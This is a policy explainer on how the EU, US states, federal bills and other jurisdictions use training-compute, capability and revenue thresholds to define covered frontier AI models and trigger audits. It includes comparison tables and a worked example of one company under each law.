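# Compute and Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI: Which Models the Law Covers and What Should Trigger an Independent Audit

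## What is a frontier AI threshold, and what does crossing one do?

A frontier AI threshold is a cutoff that singles out the most capable current AI models, or the companies that build them, for special legal duties. Most thresholds now in law are based on the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to produce a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law sets one at 10^26. Other thresholds depend on what a model can do or how large its developer is. Some AI companies also set thresholds in their own safety policies.

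In the loose sense common to all these rules, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, unlike a spam filter. Each law sets the exact boundary differently.

### Why the law singles out a few models

These laws are meant to prevent extreme harms. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives mass casualties and billion-dollar damage as examples. US state laws use the term "catastrophic risk", and the EU's nearest term is "systemic risk". Only a quite capable model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid, so most AI software in daily use could not contribute to such an event.

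The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gives another reason in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Nobody can readily predict what a frontier model will be able to do before it is built, and some of its abilities may stay unknown even afterwards. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, when the most capable models had used 5×10^25 or fewer. In the institute's reading, the threshold covered models a step beyond any that people had experience with.

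Duties also cost money, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and time, and an outside audit takes more of both. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that small startups without the capacity for even a light audit might give up on launching products. Few lawmakers want that result for a company whose model could not cause large-scale harm.

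A law on frontier AI needs a fairly exact threshold because the word "frontier" has no self-evident meaning. If a statute left it undefined, cautious companies would comply with rules that were never meant for them, and others would unknowingly break rules that did apply to them and face penalties.

### What the numbers count

Developers train a model by running a very large amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data describes one FLOP as a single calculation, such as an addition.

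The total number of operations is easy to confuse with chip speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler's (2024) defence of compute as a regulatory measure, gives an example. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week at full speed. At that pace, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations and ten thousand to reach 10^26, so developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel.

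Training a model with ten times as many operations costs roughly ten times as much. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost by dividing the total operations by the number one chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. It assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 and chips that deliver 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI training, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations. It estimates that the run cost $490 million, slightly below the range those assumptions give. Both Grok 4 figures are rough because xAI's public statements are vague.

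| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler, 2024 prices | $7 million | $70 million |
| Denain and Wu's formula and ranges | $12–56 million | $120–560 million |
| Rate implied by Grok 4 | about $10 million | about $100 million |
| Developers with a model estimated above the line, mid-2025 | about 12 | 2 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25, which stops in mid-2025 and is surely incomplete by now. The dozen developers included Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The two developers above 10^26 were xAI and Anthropic, though Epoch AI labelled the Anthropic figure speculative. Two is a minimum, because Epoch AI gave no figure for several models from OpenAI and Google.

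These prices cover only the final run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that final runs took less than a tenth of it. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over a year. A single run at 10^26 could have used up either budget. The same run is a modest expense for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the biggest data center of December 2025 could have finished about one 10^26 run a week.

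The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is partly a choice about whom to regulate. A well-funded startup can pay for a training run at 10^25, while few companies have the research budget for one at 10^26, though more do every year.

### Compute, capability and company size

There are three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a set number of training operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

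A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability. The 2023 executive order included one alongside its numerical threshold, describing models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such thresholds are now the core of company policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name capabilities that require stronger security and tighter controls on deployment once a model has them.

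A developer threshold is a test of the company. California's law places its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, this means a company that has trained or is training a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California thus combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies.

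The families of thresholds differ in when anyone can know whether a model crosses them. Compute is an input, so a developer can use the model's design and the amount of data to estimate it before training starts, and has good reason to when the run costs a hundred million dollars. A duty tied to compute can therefore begin before the model exists. In Heim and Koessler's example, a company that knows it will cross the threshold can secure its systems against theft before the run begins.

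Capability is an output of training, so testers can generally measure it only once a model has been trained. A law that relies on capability alone can still govern release, but it can do little to govern development. It also depends on test scores, which are much more open to dispute than a count of operations. Revenue can be taken from last year's accounts without any technical measurement, but it provides no information about any particular model.

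Compute can be measured early, but it is a less accurate guide to risk. Heim and Koessler reason that more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), that lower loss tends to bring more capability, and that more capability tends to bring more risk. These links are loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look, with capability tests used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

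### Coverage and the audit trigger

Lawmakers can use a threshold to decide which models and companies a law covers, or when a particular check must take place. An audit trigger is the fact or event that makes an independent audit mandatory. A number that works well for deciding coverage may work badly as an audit trigger.

A model's training-compute figure changes little after training, even when the risk it poses changes. Suppose a model passes 10^26 operations in January. In March its developer connects it to the internet and lets it run programs, and in June a user discovers that it can break into bank systems. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are useful for pre-screening models at the training stage but are not a way to govern what happens later. Brundage and colleagues think audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic deep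 assessments, reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

Other fields of regulation already separate these steps. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a thorough study. The agency uses the level to choose which sites need attention, not to measure how dangerous a site is or to schedule its next inspection.

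*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold. It names disclosure, third-party assessment and incident reporting as policies that each need a suitable scope. There is no reason to expect one threshold to suit all of them. A law can also use compute or revenue to determine which companies it covers, then require each of them to be audited once a year. This is simple to administer, but an audit may come eleven months after an important change.

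### What crossing the line brings

The mildest consequence of crossing a threshold is having to notify a regulator. A company that develops a model above the EU threshold must tell the European Commission. A slightly stronger requirement, found in California's law, is to describe safety practices publicly. The next step up is a duty to address the risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting for models with systemic risk.

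Audits are an even heavier requirement, because they let an outsider examine the basis for what the company reports. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state's current law omits those audits and the bill's requirements for safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely.

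In the strictest cases, crossing a threshold can bar the release of a model until its safeguards are adequate, or rule out building it at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several proposals for international agreements that would prohibit some training, and its table shows that the same threshold can trigger very different rules. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would forbid training above 10^25 operations. Those led by Miotti and by Aguirre would start licensing or monitoring at 10^25 and prohibit training at 10^27. Under the AI Act, a company may train and sell a model above 10^25 operations as long as it carries out the Act's duties.

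### Evaluation, audit and government review

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference matters for what a threshold can trigger.

In a model evaluation, testers give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions about pathogens, and record what it can do and what it tends to do. The developer may run these tests itself or hire someone else.

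In an independent audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, a qualified outsider with access to non-public information examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, and checks whether the claims are true and whether the company meets the standards that apply to it. Those standards may be legal duties, in which case it is a compliance audit, or the company's own published policy. An audit can include model evaluations, but it also covers things that no test of a model will uncover, such as whether the weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model) are safe from theft, or whether managers overruled their safety staff to meet a launch date. If a company reports a training-compute total just under the threshold, an auditor with access to its records can check whether the figure is right.

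Government reviewers tend to concentrate on risks close to national security, where they have expertise that private testers lack. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This testing is closer to evaluation than to audit because it mainly examines the model. A regulator comes closer to auditing when it reads a company's risk assessment and asks for the evidence behind it.

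### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Raising a compute threshold reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion.

Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk. It also spreads the regulator's attention across more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, while lawmakers designed the rules for a handful. Under-inclusion leaves a dangerous model outside the rules meant for it. This can happen with specialised models. A system trained on biological data might be hazardous in its own field but unimpressive at everything else, so the 2023 executive order set a much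 lower threshold for such models, at 10^23.

Drafters can choose which error to guard against by how they combine tests. An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024, so that an efficient model could not escape the law by using less compute. The final version covered only models that were above 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so that companies would drop out of scope as computing became cheaper. Procedures for exempting individual models can also help. The EU lets a developer argue that its model, though above the threshold, is less capable than the most advanced ones, and Brundage and colleagues suggest having regulators with enough technical knowledge to grant exemptions quickly.

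How much each error matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If developers must only notify a regulator, covering fifty harmless models does little damage, and a low threshold is the safer choice. If they face a costly audit or a ban, wrongly covering even one model causes somebody a serious loss. Heim and Koessler therefore hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

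## How do existing laws define a frontier model?

All three American state laws on frontier AI start by defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union starts from a lower threshold, 10^25, and treats it as grounds for a presumption that a developer can try to overturn. Most of the American texts then sort developers into a lighter and a heavier tier. The tests for the heavier tier range from the previous year's revenue to three years of spending on AI.

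| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Compute figure | Developer threshold | Can the developer rebut coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Presumption above 10^25; the Commission can also designate models | None | Yes, by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Rescinded in January 2025 | Above 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data) | None | No |
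| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Heavier tier: revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Replaced in March 2026 | Above 10^26 and more than $100 million in compute cost; some distilled models above $5 million | More than $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Heavier tier: revenue above $500 million | No |
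| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, main duties a year later | Above 10^26 | Heavier tier: revenue above $500 million | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced | Above 10^26 | Heavier tier: revenue above $500 million | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Not in its definitions |
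| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Above 10^25 | Heavier tier: more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | None in its official summary |

### Where 10^26 came from

The American figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order used it temporarily, requiring companies to report on models above it until the Secretary of Commerce set proper technical conditions, which the department never finished doing. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces the figure from the order to California's vetoed SB 1047 and then to SB 53. According to Maldonado, the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, after the order had been rescinded.

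California, New York and Illinois copied both the order's number and its wording. All three count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in integer arithmetic. They left out the order's much lower threshold for biological models. That omission matters because their definition of a foundation model would probably exclude a model trained only on DNA and protein sequences, whatever its size. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the current statute, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Illinois uses the same wording.

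### The EU's presumption

The AI Act singles out general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category based in principle on capability. Maldonado points out that Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no fixed figure. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and leaves it to the developer to argue otherwise.

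Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue for an exception at the same time. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category and the developer must meet all the duties that come with it.

The Commission can also extend the rules to a model below the compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, international and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this power to designate smaller models among the main differences between the EU and the United States. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what the Commission weighs, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

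The developer's size plays no part in any of this. A start-up and Google face the same line.

Developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold still generally have to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

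### California's chain of definitions

California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to cover a model below its compute threshold or exempt one above it. Its definitions, which the California Department of Technology quotes in full, build on each other. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

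The definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started a training run and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so the company cannot put off its duties until the run reaches that total.

The revenue figure determines how many obligations a developer has. Some provisions bind every frontier developer, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most apply only to large ones. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory that belongs to a group with revenue above the figure is a large frontier developer even if it sells nothing itself.

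None of these definitions uses danger as a criterion. The state laws do define catastrophic risk, roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That definition affects what a covered company must assess and report, but not which companies the law covers. A developer that could prove its model posed no such risk would still be covered.

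### New York before and after March 2026

New York's RAISE Act has had two sets of definitions, and some legal summaries still mix them up. The legislature passed the first in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The definition also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the cost figure for those models as $5 million. The Act applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

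Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make in the new year. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and the governor signed it on 27 March.

Sources disagree on whether New York still has a compute-cost test. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, that New York "requires more than $100 million in compute costs". Maldonado writes that the March amendments removed the test, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) likewise reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model.

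The statute no longer contains the cost test. The amending act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the entire original article, so no part of the old definition could survive by oversight. The new section 1420 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with no cost figure. The only dollar test for developers is revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), which its publisher checked against the official site on 14 November 2026, still carries the April revision. The Skadden note also gives New York a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk, but the statute's threshold is "more than fifty people". Both errors fit the repealed version.

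The clause on distilled models was removed along with the cost test, so a distilled model now falls under the Act only if it meets the general definition.

The amended Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI. Its definition of a "person" includes companies, partnerships and other nongovernmental organisations, but not a government that trains its own model.

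### Illinois, and the difference between the tiers

Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework. The main difference from the earlier laws is an annual independent audit, which also begins in 2028 and applies only to large frontier developers.

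Companies on the lower tier have lighter duties. In New York, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments for each model. Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator agrees to, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must also file a disclosure statement with the regulator and pay a share of the regulator's running costs.

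New York's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, from whom the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore has duties under the Act, but the clause sets no fine for ignoring them. Levi and colleagues likewise describe the Illinois penalties as a liability of large frontier developers.

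### Two federal texts

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that has not been formally introduced, would write California's definitions into federal law. Maldonado reports that the draft matches the state's language. Its main effect would be on state and local laws on AI model development, which it would override for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

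Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but replaces the states' test for companies. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very* large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, and the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month.

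The spending half counts money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any AI, not only frontier models, regardless of how the company accounts for the expense.

Suppose two companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The first is a young laboratory with $20 million in yearly revenue and investors who fund $700 million of AI work a year. The FRONTIER Act would classify it as large, but all three states place it in their lower tier. The second has $600 million in yearly revenue and spends $200 million of it on AI. The states classify it as large, but its AI spending of $600 million over three years would be below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

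The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers to have an assessment by a licensed outside body as well. It will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### California's AB 1

In California, AB 1, or the ASSURE Act, was introduced at the start of the legislature's new session and would replace SB 53's thresholds. It would lower the model threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026). The summary on the sponsor's website, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), describes a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Some duties would apply to all frontier developers, but only large ones would have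 to accept state-assigned evaluators working inside the company.

The bill would change both the compute threshold and the financial threshold. Going by Epoch AI's list, the lower compute figure would have covered about a dozen developers in mid-2025 instead of two. The switch from revenue to spending would put some companies with modest sales in the heavier tier. It would also exclude companies with large sales but small frontier research budgets, though such companies are less likely to have trained a frontier model.

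California would then use the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not its method. In the EU, a model's capability can still be disputed after it crosses that threshold. The summary of AB 1 includes no such step.

### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify and reduce risks over the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations.

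The British government announced in July 2024 that it would introduce legislation to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, so no statute specifies which models it tests.

China regulates generative AI by how it is used. Its 2023 interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures contain no compute threshold, so a small chatbot with a wide audience can face more scrutiny than a huge model used only inside a laboratory.

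### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must report to the legislature on whether to update them. It must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before it starts training. It must also align them with any federal definition, as far as that serves the state law's purposes. New York and Illinois have looser arrangements, in which the agency in charge can suggest changes in a yearly report, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029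 in Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the figures by regulation, but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, and a new figure would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself.

### One model under every law

Suppose a company has $300 million in yearly revenue and spends $150 million a year on frontier research. It trained its largest model with 5×10^25 operations and offers that model in Europe and throughout the United States. The table below also covers a later successor trained with 2×10^26 operations, assuming the company's revenue stays the same.

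| Instrument | Model at 5×10^25 | Successor at 2×10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, with full systemic-risk duties unless the company rebuts the presumption | The same |
| 2023 executive order (when in force) | Not covered | Covered; must report to the government |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, lighter tier |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Not covered, unless distilled from a frontier model | Covered with full duties if the run cost more than $100 million |
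| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Not covered | Covered, lighter tier |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not covered | Covered, lighter tier; no audit |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Covered, lighter tier |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered, but below the "large" tier |
| California AB 1 | Covered, heavier tier | Covered, heavier tier |

In Europe, the first model is at five times the threshold, so the presumption applies. The company could point out that Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute, but the presumption concerns capability, so this would help only if the model were also clearly less capable than the leading models.

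Under the first version of the RAISE Act, coverage would have depended on how the company made the model. At Grok 4's rate of about $10 million per 10^25 operations, the training run cost about $50 million. That is far above the $5 million threshold for distilled models, so the model could have counted as a frontier model if it was distilled from one. Even then, the Act would not have applied to the company unless its total compute spending on frontier models exceeded $100 million. The successor would have cost about $200 million at the same rate, enough to meet both the model test and the developer test in a single run. Under the amended Act, the company would fall in the lighter tier with the same successor, because the company's revenue is $200 million below the threshold.

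The company would meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, since its $900 million over three years is many times the $50 million required. But it would spend too little to fall in the large tier. At $150 million a year, it would spend $450 million in 36 months, and another $200 million for the successor would still leave it well short of $1 billion.

The company has no duties under SB 53 today. If it is based in California, AB 1 would place it in the heavier tier with the same model and budget, and it would have a state-assigned evaluator on its premises. Cutting its frontier research spending to $90 million a year would move it to the lighter tier, but the model would still be covered.

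## Why is there no common international definition?

No treaty or international body defines a frontier model, and no government has proposed a definition for international agreement. The drafters of the existing laws knew each other's work, though. According to CSIS, the 2023 executive order, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, was a benchmark for the Europeans then negotiating the AI Act, who settled on a tenth of that number. Some of the same experts advised in both the US and Europe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the code and the California report on frontier AI.

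The better explanations for the lack of a common definition are the harms each law addresses, the state of capability testing, national interests and legal form, though some of these matter more than others.

### Different harms

The three American state laws cover much the same dangers: cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, loss of control over the model itself, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The harm must also reach mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how developers can meet the AI Act's duties, also covers harmful manipulation. The EU's threshold for a serious incident is much lower, and the death of one person or a violation of fundamental rights can meet it.

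There is little evidence that the EU chose a lower threshold because its list of harms is longer. A longer list is a reason for a lower threshold, since a model might manipulate voters well before it could help anyone build a weapon, but three of the four systemic risks that Maldonado lists from the code also appear in the American laws. People who agree on the harm can also disagree on the number. Researchers and campaigners who want a treaty to prevent catastrophe from frontier AI have proposed bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Different aims explain why developers must assess and report different things in Europe and America, but they explain much less of the gap between 10^25 and 10^26.

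### No shared scale of capability

To set a common capability threshold, governments would have to run the same tests and interpret the results in the same way. The nearest thing to a shared method is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), developed by government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. It covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It excludes tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than with, say, an internet search. Lawmakers would want to know the uplift from a model that might help a novice make a pathogen.

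The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. An institute can use it to run a set of virology questions properly, but the guidance does not specify what score should concern a government.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, finds that experts in many jurisdictions agree that today's evaluations fall short, even where their governments regulate differently. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 G7 summit, notes that there are no agreed international standards for testing the safety of AI agents before deployment.

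The United States has a process for setting a capability threshold, but other countries could hardly adopt the result. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a benchmark of cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the definition. The benchmark is classified, so foreign regulators cannot apply it, and it does not cover biological weapons.

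The missing scale helps explain why lawmakers fell back on compute, but not why they chose different amounts of it. An arithmetic operation is the same in Brussels and Sacramento, so governments could agree on a compute figure, but they have no way to show that one figure is better than another. Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for the current definitions. Without one, drafters can justify copying another government's number as easily as picking their own.

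### Hosts, hopefuls and users

Frontier AI development is highly concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent.

A government with no frontier developer has little to regulate at home and may care more about getting access to the technology. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Access had become a pressing concern by then. In June, according to CSIS, the US government blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

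The United States and China are building separate international groups. Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization has 29, none of them Western. Even in technical work, national interest is explicit. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network of institutes.

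National interests explain the lack of a forum that could settle the definition better than they explain the thresholds themselves. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let an outside body decide which of its models count. If interests determined the thresholds, the jurisdictions that host frontier developers should have the most lenient rules. The US federal government fits this pattern, because its executive order is voluntary and expressly disclaims any licensing. But California, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, passed the first American law of this kind, and its legislators are now considering a stricter one. CSIS found that EU member states were reluctant to put any obligations on frontier developers, yet the EU ended up with the lower threshold.

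### Legal form

Even with the same compute threshold, laws would cover different models if they applied it differently. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary for coverage, so a model below it can also be covered. The threshold in the 2023 executive order was both sufficient and necessary, as are those in the state laws.

If the EU raised its figure to 10^26 to match California's, the two laws would still cover different models. A wasteful developer that used 2×10^26 operations on a mediocre model would be covered in California but could argue for an exemption in Europe. An efficient developer with an outstanding model at 5×10^25 would be outside California's law, but the European Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk. An early draft of California's SB 53 was closer to the European method because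 it would have had the attorney general propose rules, subject to the legislature's approval, for smaller developers that turned out to be dangerous. Lawmakers dropped that clause.

Voluntary commitments differ even more, because a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. To adopt a common definition, governments would therefore have to agree on the number, on whether to allow exceptions and, if so, on who grants them.

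### What the attempts at convergence produced

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. CSIS counts 20 signatories. They promised to withhold models whose risks were unacceptable, but each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. Anthropic acted in line with the pledge in April 2026, when it offered Mythos only to vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. No authority could have forced it to do so. An outside tracker of the commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse.

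The commitments contain no common threshold for which models count as frontier models, but their procedures have spread, and governments and companies largely agree on how to govern these models. CSIS compared the commitments with six American state bills, the EU code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four duties in all nine texts: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them.

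The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, has followed a similar course. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* says the G7 has produced principles and codes of conduct on AI but no enforceable regulation. Officials updated the process's reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention it. At that summit, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), company heads proposed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. The meeting produced no binding commitments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept the proposal if they and civil society help write the standards and the standards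 are enforceable. Otherwise, the companies would have a large say in setting the threshold at which their own duties apply.

Governments founded the network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024, and China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, member governments dropped "safety" from the network's name and narrowed its work, turning towards the science of measurement. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July as they completed their first guidance document and will next work on testing agents. This work could eventually support a capability scale, but no member has announced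 plans for a legal threshold.

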